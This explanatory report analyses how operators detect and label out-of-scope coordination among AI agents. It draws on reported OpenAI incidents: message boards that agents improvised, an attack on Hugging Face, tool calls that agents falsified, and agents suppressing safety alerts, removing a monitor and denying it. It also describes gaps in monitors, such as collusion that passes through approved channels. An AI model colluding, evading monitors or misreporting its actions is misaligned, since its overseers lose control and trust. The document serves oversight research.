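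If they are right, some OpenAI employees took action over one message board less than a week before others decided to let agents using another one continue. Nolan reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In its public statement on the wiki, it did not say what it had known or when.

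The moderators deleted the posts as unwanted pages, while the researchers called them collusion. OpenAI described them as a case of misalignment, in which an AI system doesn't do what people intend, and considered them similar to cases it had already disclosed. In the same statement, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment that shows up in training, evaluation or deployment.

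How the wiki activity is classified affects who learns about it. Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose it, but the European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI treated the activity as a serious incident when its staff first saw it or only after the researchers had published.

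Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans* reports that OpenAI said the wiki activity was not connected to the Hugging Face incident. The researchers also believe that different agents were involved. But both groups shared answers and ways around restrictions, and both began in May. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved in the Hugging Face attack had tended to improvise message boards since at least that month. The two cases may therefore have a common origin in training, even if no agent took part in both.

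The public record of the wiki has different gaps from METR's. Anyone can download the posts, so other researchers can check the counts. Only OpenAI and METR can do this for the package store. But the posts don't include the agents' chains of thought, so they show what the agents told each other and not why. Some pages are lost because the sites didn't save very short edits.

Other boards may exist. By September 10, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most finds consist of a handful of posts, and much of the activity is unconfirmed. In most cases the volunteers don't know which company ran the agents, so they can't find out whether the agents had permission to write there.

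## What monitoring and retrospective review can show

When agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI already had monitors that read chains of thought, but it wasn't running them on the evaluations involved, so investigators had to reconstruct the agents' coordination from records. Operators can both monitor agents as they work and search their records later for whatever the monitors missed.

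### Message counts and baselines

Live monitoring often starts with a *baseline*, a record of how agents behave when nothing is wrong. *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies*, customer guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends measuring how often agents message each other, how often each workflow runs, how quickly agents respond, how often exchanges between each pair fail, and which agents are in contact. The operator records these during normal operation, and software raises an alarm when one of them leaves its usual range. AWS warns that without a baseline, the software either raises too many false alarms or misses anomalies.

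In an invented example, coders A and B exchange about 40 messages a day, with a standard deviation of 6, and the monitor raises an alarm above 58. The company then asks them to read each other's drafts before the reviewer does, and their messages rise to 90 a day. The alarm now goes off every day, although the company ordered the change. Once the monitor has adjusted to the new volume, which has a standard deviation of 10, its threshold might rise to 120. Another ten messages a day about something else would then rarely set it off. The coders' deal to pass off unfinished work took only a proposal and a reply, so a volume limit would probably have missed it at either threshold.

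Using a baseline also assumes that the agents were acting within scope when it was recorded. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes in the package store in mid-May, so a baseline from June would have included the notes as normal behavior.

The operator also has to choose what to count. METR found about 20 million entries in the part of the store that held the main message board. About 1.2 million belonged to the agents' messages and files, and less than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use. A monitor that counted entries there would surely have raised an alarm, though staff might have attributed it to overload. The count would also have been a poor measure of conversation, because fewer than 6,000 files took up more than a million entries.

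### Interactions as a graph

Counts leave out the order of events. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) captures it by representing a team's work as a graph. Each agent or tool is a node, and each message or tool call is an arrow between two nodes. Before a run, the system maps every interaction the set-up allows. During the run, it records the interactions that occur and checks whether each agent keeps to its role, whether any message contains something suspicious, and whether a sequence of steps matches a known attack.

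The last check could catch coder A labelling a test as unreliable and coder B then deleting it, but only if someone had already put that sequence on the list of attacks. He et al. considered treating every path outside the predicted workflows as a possible attack, but concluded that this would cause too many false positives. Instead, a language model proposes risky paths based on the agents' permissions and known weaknesses, and security experts revise the list. This keeps new permitted workflows from automatically raising an alarm, but it also means the check can miss new kinds of out-of-scope coordination.

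Activity that follows a listed path may still be harmful. In the paper's first case study, an email assistant, the attacks followed the same paths as permitted replies, so the system had to examine the messages' content and destinations. Both case studies used instructions that an outsider had planted in an email or a file. The paper includes collusion among the threats it says the system can detect, but it doesn't test agents that decide to collude on their own, and it gives no false-positive rate.

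### Effects of a new workflow

The request that A and B read each other's drafts would affect each signal differently.

| Signal | Likely effect of the new workflow | What the signal can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Message volume and delegation | False alarms until the operator updates the baseline | A deal that takes two messages |
| Channels in use | A false alarm if drafts travel by a route that isn't on the list | A deal made through the approved tool |
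| Tool calls | False alarms when coders open files they never opened before | Why a coder opened a file |
| Chain of thought | A false alarm if nobody has told the monitor about the new workflow | A breach by an agent that thinks it is following the rules |

Of these signals, only chains of thought might directly reveal an agent's reasons. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading them can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, although this advantage may be fragile. In the July incident, agents wrote openly about deceiving the scoring program. METR found that they wanted to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, perhaps because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. Agents that expect their reasoning to be read might write less openly.

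An agent's chain of thought can also reflect a sincere but mistaken belief about what the operator permits. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. A monitor that read only the last step would find an agent that believed it had permission. To detect the mistake, the monitor would need information showing that agents on the board couldn't grant permission.

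### A flat rate and a rising one

After the incident, OpenAI used its latest monitoring methods to search records of millions of past runs. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat while the more serious kind rose sharply.

Both trends can occur together if serious cases are a small share of the total. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 runs early in training contain unauthorised communication and 2 of those cases are serious, and later the total is still 100 but 12 are serious. The serious rate has risen sixfold while the total has stayed the same. OpenAI plots the serious cases on an enlarged scale, which suggests they remained a small share.

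The broad class seems to cover any exchange through an improvised channel between agents that didn't have the official collaboration tool, because those agents had no permission to communicate at all. It is less clear how OpenAI counted a note that an agent left for itself and that nobody else had read yet.

OpenAI describes the serious class only by example, as sharing unintended data with other agents. Its blog post calls these cases "severe" and its technical report calls them "more significant", but neither gives the criteria the monitor used. The note of May 12 was the first post on OpenAI's first message board, but it would probably fall into the milder class if sharing data is the test, because the agent was asking for a file and had nothing to share.

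OpenAI also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor better at recognising such behaviour. The tuned monitor may recognise late, well-developed forms of communication more easily than early ones. If so, part of the rise would be an artefact of the monitor. To check this, people could label a sample of transcripts from the start and end of the training run without knowing which end each came from.

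Severity can depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop an incident, as well as on what agents share. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* sorts incidents into four tiers by the oversight required. The lowest tier concerns staying within the bounds of the task. Higher tiers involve subverting routine security or monitoring, and the highest involves resisting an active investigation or an attempt at shutdown. Agents that openly swapped answers where a routine check would find them might rank low on this scale, even though the exchange would be serious by OpenAI's example.

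Staff can use either scale to see trends that a yes-or-no label would miss and to help decide what to read first. But someone still has to decide whether a case belongs on the scale. For example, the notes in the coders' shared folder might be the mildest kind of breach, or no breach at all.

### Replaying a known incident

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the "initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the main board started on the evening of July 8, more than two days before the first successful exploit against Hugging Face, and the agents wrote frankly about what they were doing. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation.

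OpenAI doesn't say what would have triggered the alert. It says its monitors look for signs such as deception, cheating, data theft and attempts to get around security, but the published list doesn't mention unauthorised coordination. Agents reaching the internet might therefore have triggered the alert, in which case the replay provides little evidence about whether the monitor can recognise a message board.

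A replay of the incident also can't measure false alarms, because it tests the monitor only on a case OpenAI already knows is bad. A monitor that flagged every transcript would also have paged the team in time. To estimate the false-positive rate, OpenAI would have to run the monitor on permitted work and have people check what it flagged. The sample should include the hardest permitted cases, such as agents that attack a test program as instructed or share findings through the official tool. Neither the technical report nor the blog post gives a false-positive rate.

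OpenAI doesn't say whether the deployed monitor includes the improvements it made with hindsight. If the monitor does include them, the replay tested it on a case that had helped to shape it. Incidents discovered later that look different from that case would be a fairer test.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by the company's researchers, uses a measure that does account for false alarms. It multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of good cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 5% of good ones scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% raises the score only to 0.891, although staff would receive a fifth as many false alarms. An operator with thousands of agents therefore needs to see the two rates separately.

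### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

Paging staff earlier might not have stopped the attack, because they would still have had to stop the run, and on June 27 they chose not to. OpenAI's system is now meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, the company now expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the page.

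The false-positive rate matters more when an alert that staff can't clear stops work. Suppose an evaluation runs 20,000 agents that all keep to their instructions, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of them, paging staff each time. Staff would get 100 pages and, at up to 30 minutes each, spend up to 50 hours investigating them. If this happened every week, responders might ask for a higher alert threshold.

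To clear an alert about coordination, responders have to show that the operator permitted it. When an agent attacks a program, they can look up whether that program was its assigned target. But if coder A leaves notes in a shared folder and the company never decided whether to allow this, responders have no decision to look up, and a strict reading of the rule would require a pause. That is sensible in an evaluation, where a pause uses up some time and computing power. In a team that customers depend on, managers might be tempted to approve anything ambiguous to keep the team running.

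OpenAI is also drawing up escalation triggers, including "unauthorized cross-agent or cross-run coordination". It has not published how severe it will consider such coordination, so it is unclear whether this trigger will page anyone or start the 30-minute clock. The cross-run part should be easier to apply, because agents in separate runs normally have no reason to communicate, and evidence that a message passed between them is nearly enough to show a violation. Within one run, staff also have to find out what the agents were allowed to discuss.

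An incident's severity rating can matter as much as its detection. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases, disclosed in October, in which agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring during ordinary engineering work. OpenAI gave neither case its top rating, which is the only one that pages the security team immediately. Neither run stopped automatically.

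Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Automatic blocking suits these events because a test's designers can usually prohibit them in advance. Few operators could do the same for messages between agents that are supposed to work together.

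### Searches of old transcripts

Retrospective searches can cover far more records than people could read, but they may find a breach long after it happened. On July 23, 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cyber evaluations, found cases in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all cyber evaluations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the wider search that followed covered 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, all in evaluations built by one outside partner. A classifier that wrongly flagged one transcript in 100,000 would have produced about 4,800 false flags in this search. Four is a minimum, because nobody knows how many incidents the search missed. The search was also for models that had reached real systems, so its results are weak evidence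 of how often agents coordinated outside their scope.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a case during routine work. Its *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation. METR links to the report as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

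### The cost of a close reading

METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident examined far fewer records in much more depth. In six days on site, its investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts, many of which were several million tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, and a million of them is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If each transcript were only a million tokens long, one person would still need more than 30 working years to read them all.

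The investigators therefore had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 in API credits for model access, which OpenAI provided free, or roughly $300 per transcript, including repeated analyses. At that rate, analyzing Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would have cost nearly $150 billion, so a search on that scale has to be far cheaper per transcript and probably much shallower.

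The labels were unreliable despite the money spent. METR ran 12 searches over the full collection, each for one kind of behaviour, such as tampering with transcripts or warning a human. The search for tampering found the 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified tool calls, but it missed several other cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. An earlier search for deception had missed this kind of tampering entirely. Nobody has a complete list of the tampering, so METR can't calculate what share its search missed.

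The analysis agents also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents together wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators struggled to check. The investigators had no time to read and use much of the output from the searches for large joint projects and team structures, although both searches bore directly on how the agents being studied coordinated.

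The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. In a test on about 139,000 actions with known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by roughly nine hours. Such an error matters when an investigator needs to know whether an agent read a message before or after it acted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about agents' tools, and give them to investigators on request. For coordination, the logs should also record who read each message and when.

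METR also worried about the analysts' judgement, partly because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model as the analysts. It noticed no lies, but wasn't confident it would have detected any. It found that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change an innocent description. The first analyst didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, reviewing the case, suggested that the first had, if anything, made it sound too serious, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board.

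## Why unclear intentions make labels unreliable

A detector's error rates come from comparing its flags with *labels*, which record whether each case was permitted or out of scope. A detector may be more accurate than the labels, but a test against them can't show it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 exchanges are out of scope and a detector flags exactly those 20. If the labeller also marks 10 permitted exchanges as out of scope, the detector will seem to have missed 10 of 30. If the labeller instead overlooks 5 of the 20, a quarter of the detector's flags will look like false alarms. In both cases, a worse detector that repeated the labeller's mistakes would get a perfect score.

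In this example, every exchange has a right answer, and the labeller gets some of them wrong. In practice, often nobody has decided what the operator permits, so the labeller has to guess.

People disagree even when they answer the same written question. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the three people who rated transcripts for *Colosseum* reached 0.76 on whether collusion occurred, 0.64 on tampering with decisions elsewhere, and 0.51 on persuasion, deception and manipulation. By a common rule of thumb, agreement should be at least 0.8, or at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Only the collusion question, the plainest of the three, meets the lower threshold, and none meets the higher one.

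### Three ways to leave the scope unclear

Sometimes an action has no correct label because the operator hasn't decided whether the task allows it. When OpenAI searched its training records for cheating, the vast majority of what it found involved looking up answers on public websites or in version history. Checking a repository's history to see how a colleague fixed a similar bug is good work for a coder, but it is cheating if the task is meant to measure what the agent can do unaided. OpenAI acknowledges that finding hidden efficiencies and shortcuts can be the desired behaviour, which makes the boundary difficult to draw during training.

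OpenAI's handling of the wiki message board shows the same problem at the level of company policy. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company didn't disclose the activity partly because it wasn't a security incident and the company had no criteria for reporting anything less serious. On September 16, OpenAI published criteria in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports, some of which involved models using software repositories or websites to communicate. Much the same behaviour had become reportable because OpenAI had adopted criteria, without any change in what the agents did.

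An operator may also have a preference that it hasn't stated. In April 2026, OpenAI asked a group of agents to complete a workbook together using only local files. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the agents had trouble passing files to each other, so one of them uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link. The agents had permission to cooperate, but OpenAI presumably never wanted its files made public. "Only local files" could mean that the agents should use no other material, or that the files should stay where they were. A labeller who had only the instruction might judge the upload to be in scope, while one who knew the company's habits probably wouldn't. The company could at least tell them which label was right, because its preference existed before the agents started.

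In other cases, the agent's actions don't fit the operator's instruction. OpenAI told an agent in training to publish a post with a particular date in its "updated" time, but the interface couldn't set that time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time from there. It received a positive reward, which works much like a label in training because it marks the behaviour as something to repeat. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased over one of the training runs behind the Hugging Face attack.

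The two cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring in October 2026 also began with instructions written for a different situation. In the first, on October 3, a researcher asked an agent to build test tasks from employees' feedback in a Slack channel and told it not to post in Slack while searching. Then a safety monitor stalled, and the agent had to decide whether automatic safety alerts counted as messages. Help Net Security reports that the agent first decided they didn't. Its helper agent agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then reversed its decision and had the helper suppress the alerts. It told the researcher only that no messages had been sent.

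In the second case, a user asked an agent to copy some code from a reference version without changing the existing tools. Another agent had already told this agent never to disable the monitor. When it delegated the job to a helper, it weakened that instruction to keeping the monitor "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both it and the helper took the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. The original instruction was clear, but a labeller who read only the helper's instructions might call the removal permitted. In both cases the agents coordinated through ordinary delegation, so a detector that looked only for improvised channels would have flagged neither.

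According to OpenAI, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, the agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. Unclear wording doesn't explain why the second agent denied having removed the monitor when the user asked directly. OpenAI thinks the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). It plans to test whether the models don't understand why monitoring matters or have a particular tendency to evade it, partly by restarting agents from the same point and comparing what they do.

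OpenAI therefore can't yet label why its agents acted, even with full access to the transcripts and the models. It can still label what they did as unauthorized, because nobody with the authority to approve weakening the monitor had approved it. Labellers would do well to record the act and the motive separately, because testing a detector for "deliberate evasion" requires motive labels that even OpenAI doesn't have.

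### Six events under three rules

The team of four shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose the company tests a detector on six events and considers three ways to label them:

- Under a *channel rule*, an event is out of scope if agents exchange information outside the message tool.
- Under a *permission rule*, it is out of scope if an agent uses access that the company's settings did not give it.
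- Under an *objective rule*, it is out of scope if it works against what the company wants from the team, which is working features that the reviewer has checked independently.

The detector gives each event a score from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.5. The scores are invented.

| Event | Score | Channel rule | Permission rule | Objective rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: A uses the message tool to tell B what inputs a function takes | 0.1 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
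| Deal: A and B agree in the message tool to call unfinished work complete | 0.7 | Permitted | Permitted | Out of scope |
| Notes: A leaves notes on failed attempts in the shared folder and B reads them | 0.8 | Out of scope | Permitted | Permitted |
| Secret test: the reviewer sends B one of its tests through the message tool | 0.4 | Permitted | Permitted | Out of scope |
| Login: A sends B its login through the message tool so that B can install a missing package | 0.2 | Permitted | Out of scope | Permitted |
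| Copied tests: A gets into the reviewer's locked folder and puts its tests in the shared folder for B | 0.9 | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

The rules give the same result only for the inputs and the copied tests. The permission rule allows the secret test because the reviewer may read its own tests and send messages, and B never opens the locked folder. The objective rule allows the login because it helps the coders finish the feature, though a security team would object.

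The detector flags the deal, the notes and the copied tests whichever rule the company chooses, but its results differ a great deal.

| Labels from | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Correct overall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel rule | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Permission rule | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0.63 |
| Objective rule | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 6 | 0.78 |

The detector ranks every out-of-scope event above every permitted one when the labels come from the channel rule, but half its decisions are wrong when they come from the permission rule. Someone selling the detector could make it look better by choosing which labels to use, without changing its code. A customer who read only "AUROC 1.00" could not tell that the detector misses a shared login.

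Six events are too few to estimate anything, and the size of the difference in real records would depend on how common each kind of event is. For example, if the coders left notes every hour and never shared a login, nearly all the disagreement would be about notes.

The choice remains even if the rules are combined. If breaking any one rule puts an event out of scope, everything except the message about inputs is out of scope, including the useful notes. If an event has to break all three, only the copied tests are out of scope, and the deal to mislead the reviewer is permitted.

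### Why no specification covers every case

A longer specification from the company wouldn't fully prevent such disagreements, for reasons economists have worked out by studying contracts. They call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't state what the parties must do in every situation that might arise, and nearly all contracts are incomplete. People can't foresee everything, and writing down what they do foresee takes time and may not be worth it for unlikely events. There is also little point in including requirements that no court could check, such as trying hard.

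The company's six-rule specification had a gap of each kind. Nobody foresaw the notes, a full list of what the reviewer may reveal about a failed test would have been very long, and the coders' beliefs are hard to check.

Contracts between people work despite their gaps because legal default terms, trade customs and a widely shared sense of what is reasonable help to fill them. A decorator asked to paint everything in the kitchen white will leave the smoke alarm alone. If the decorator did paint over it, few courts would accept that "everything" included the alarm.

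The agent in the Slack case at first interpreted its instructions in much the same way, reasoning that a ban on posting messages doesn't cover safety alerts. The agent and its helper both evidently knew the convention, but the agent then decided against applying it. Operators therefore can't assume that an agent will fill a gap in its instructions as a sensible employee would, even when its reasoning shows that it knows how.

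Developers can write their own default terms. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by thezvi, describes a model that OpenAI told to post its results only to Slack, although the public instructions for the task said to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its environment and then submitted them on GitHub. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* points out that OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, covers this conflict in two ways. An explicit instruction from the person in charge outranks text that comes with the task, and a model that is unsure should ask before doing anything costly or irreversible. These defaults make the case easy to label even though the instructions conflicted.

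The essay also notes that OpenAI's public report on the incident never mentions the Model Spec. Readers can tell that the company considers the behaviour wrong, but not which requirement the model broke. If each label named the rule that was broken, a second person could check the label, and the company could see which cases had no rule.

Specifications also change after things go wrong. OpenAI already expected Auto-Review, the model that checks its coding agents' actions, to block attempts to get around security measures. After the October cases, OpenAI added specific instructions about monitoring. Specifications usually improve through such amendments, but each one may change the labels of old cases. A detector's scores from before and after an amendment can't be compared unless someone relabels the test.

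Economists also ask who has the right to decide when a contract doesn't cover a situation. In a company's own agent team, the company has that right. In practice, the agent decides first because it has to do something, and a labeller who may have no authority over the team later decides whether the agent was right. The company might never consider the question.

### What antitrust law does with parallel conduct

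Courts have long had to decide cases in which firms behave alike but nothing proves that they agreed to. The main US law against cartels forbids agreements that restrain trade, but it allows firms to make the same choices independently. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued the large regional telephone companies, alleging that they had agreed to stay out of each other's territories and to hold back new rivals. The complaint rested mainly on the companies' similar behaviour. The Supreme Court ruled that a complaint must include facts that suggest an agreement. Parallel conduct alone does not establish one, because each company might have had its own reasons for staying in its territory.

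Courts therefore look for further evidence, often called "plus factors", such as messages between the firms or decisions that would make sense for a firm only if it expected the others to do the same.

An investigator could borrow this approach for the silent split, in which coders A and B exchange no messages but leave each other's favourite tickets alone. This is parallel conduct, and it would look more like an arrangement if A repeatedly passed up work that suited it, gained nothing by doing so, and stopped as soon as B took one of A's favourites. Without such evidence, the two may simply have learned who is good at what.

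The comparison with competing firms fails in several places. Their agreement is itself the offence, so a message that proves it nearly settles the case, whereas A and B are supposed to make agreements routinely. Idowu and colleagues contrast human cartels, whose meeting minutes can provide direct proof, with AI systems, where shared training data can make agents look coordinated when they aren't. In a team of coding agents, investigators may have every message and still not know whether the company would have objected. *Colosseum* also had complete records, but couldn't fully separate the effect of its private channel's secrecy from the effect of the extra opportunity to communicate.

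Plus factors also rely on knowing what each firm wants. A telephone company wants profit, so a court can ask whether turning away customers was in its interest. It is much less clear what would be against a coding agent's interest.

The law is also public and applies to every firm in the market, whereas a scope belongs to one operator, who may have told nobody about it and can change it overnight. This makes labels less stable, but it also means a labeller can often ask the operator what they would have wanted in the case at hand, which a judge can't ask the legislature.

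The consequences of a mistake also differ. The Court in *Twombly* worried about forcing companies into an expensive search for evidence because of a complaint with little factual support. An operator already holds its agents' records and can read them without anyone's consent. If it pauses a run in which the agents did nothing wrong, it loses some time and computing power. It can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence than a court would need, as long as nobody then uses the pause as proof that the agents broke a rule.

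Two other tools from competition law may transfer better than the standard of proof. One is a certificate, described by Idowu and colleagues, in which bidders declare that they haven't consulted their competitors. Certificates don't stop firms from talking, but they make firms easier to prosecute, because signing a false one is itself an offence. An operator could similarly have agents declare which channels they used. Agents can make false declarations, as the one that denied removing the monitor did. But a false declaration would be a clear breach even if it was unclear whether the agent was allowed to use the channel, so the labeller would have one fewer judgement to make.

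Authorities can also change the rules for the future without deciding how to classify past conduct. When the European Commission found that container shipping companies were signalling price rises through public announcements, it had them stop publishing such plans instead of fining them. The software company could likewise ban or allow notes in the shared folder without ruling on the existing ones. That would be enough for running the team, but the old notes would remain unlabelled and therefore useless for testing a detector.

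### Whether serious cases are obvious

Some serious breaches are easy to recognise, even if minor ones, such as those involving shared folders, are not. All three rules put the copied tests out of scope, and no plausible reading of OpenAI's instructions permitted an attack on Hugging Face. A detector that reliably caught only such cases would be very useful.

OpenAI's on-call staff let the June 27 run continue even though responders had already found the message board. The decision looks obviously wrong now because people know what happened in July. OpenAI doesn't seem to think it's self-evident how serious an incident is, either. Under its September framework, researchers report possible misalignment to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. The company also plans to develop more objective criteria for what it discloses.

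The objection also affects testing. If a test contains only breaches that ended badly and cases that everyone considers innocent, detectors will do well on it. But the test leaves out cases like June 27, when there was still time to act and reasonable people could disagree about what they were seeing. An operator who wants early warnings needs to know how a detector handles those cases.

### What operators can do about unclear cases

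The simplest remedy is to forbid anything that isn't on an approved list. This works best where agents need only a few things and the operator knows what they are. OpenAI now restricts traffic out of its research systems to a small set of approved destinations, and allows many exceptions only case by case. Any other connection is a breach, whatever the agent intended, so two labellers should always agree. Restricting teamwork in the same way has much greater drawbacks. Idowu and colleagues warn that heavy-handed measures against coordination can make agents too cautious to cooperate when they should.

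Asking the operator is better suited to questions that have an answer nobody wrote down. The model in the Slack and GitHub case could have asked one short question before submitting its results on GitHub, and the reply would have prevented a public action that was hard to undo. Getting agents to ask is difficult, though. Both agents in the October cases noticed a question about the monitor and answered it themselves.

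Labellers can also ask the operator afterwards, but hindsight may distort the reply. An operator who knows that a message board led to a break-in will probably condemn the first note anyone left on it. It would be fairer to show the operator the note without saying what came next, and to mix it with notes that led to nothing. This takes time from people who know the system well, and they may find they have no answer. They then have to decide on one, which can go into the specification.

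Having several people label each case helps show where the scope is unclear. *Colosseum*'s raters agreed least on the question about persuasion, deception and manipulation, so detector scores based on it deserve less trust. Using several raters is expensive because each person has to read every transcript. Raters can also agree for bad reasons, such as a shared assumption that anything in an approved channel is fine.

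Taking a majority vote can make the problem worse by hiding disagreement. Suppose three people label the six events, each using a different one of the three rules. They agree on two events but split two to one on the deal, the notes, the secret test and the shared login. The majority labels all four "permitted", so a reader who saw only the final labels would think the team had a single breach. If the company also published the votes, the reader would see that most of the labels were in dispute.

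Severity grades let a company respond to serious cases without first settling the minor ones. For training runs, OpenAI plans to set thresholds that separate misalignment it must contain at once from misalignment it can address later in the run or before the next run. Staff who disagree about whether a note is a breach may still agree that it can wait.

However, grading moves much of the disagreement to the choice of cut-off. *Colosseum*'s private channel raised the average judge score by about half a point on a five-point scale. The researchers can be statistically confident that the true rise is more than 0.34 points, but they can't be confident of a higher minimum. Someone who thinks a third of a point is enough to matter can therefore report a finding, while someone who requires half a point can't. Researchers who choose the cut-off after seeing the results can choose one that gives the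 conclusion they want.

Finally, labellers could mark a case as "undetermined". This is the most accurate label when the operator never decided, and it keeps guesses out of the test. If the company marked the four disputed events this way, the detector would be right about both of the others, but reporting 100% accuracy would be misleading because the hard cases are missing. The company could instead report that the detector is right about between two and six of the six events, depending on how the four are eventually resolved. A range that wide shows that writing a clearer scope would do more for the measurement than improving the detector.

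Marking a case undetermined is also easy to abuse, since it lets a busy reviewer avoid an argument. It also leaves open what responders should do with agents that are still running. OpenAI's rule is that staff should pause activity they can't clear within 30 minutes, which treats an undetermined case as a breach for the time being. A company could limit the abuse by sending every undetermined case to a named person with a deadline for deciding it. If the same kind of case keeps coming back, that person either isn't deciding the cases or isn't telling the agents what was decided.
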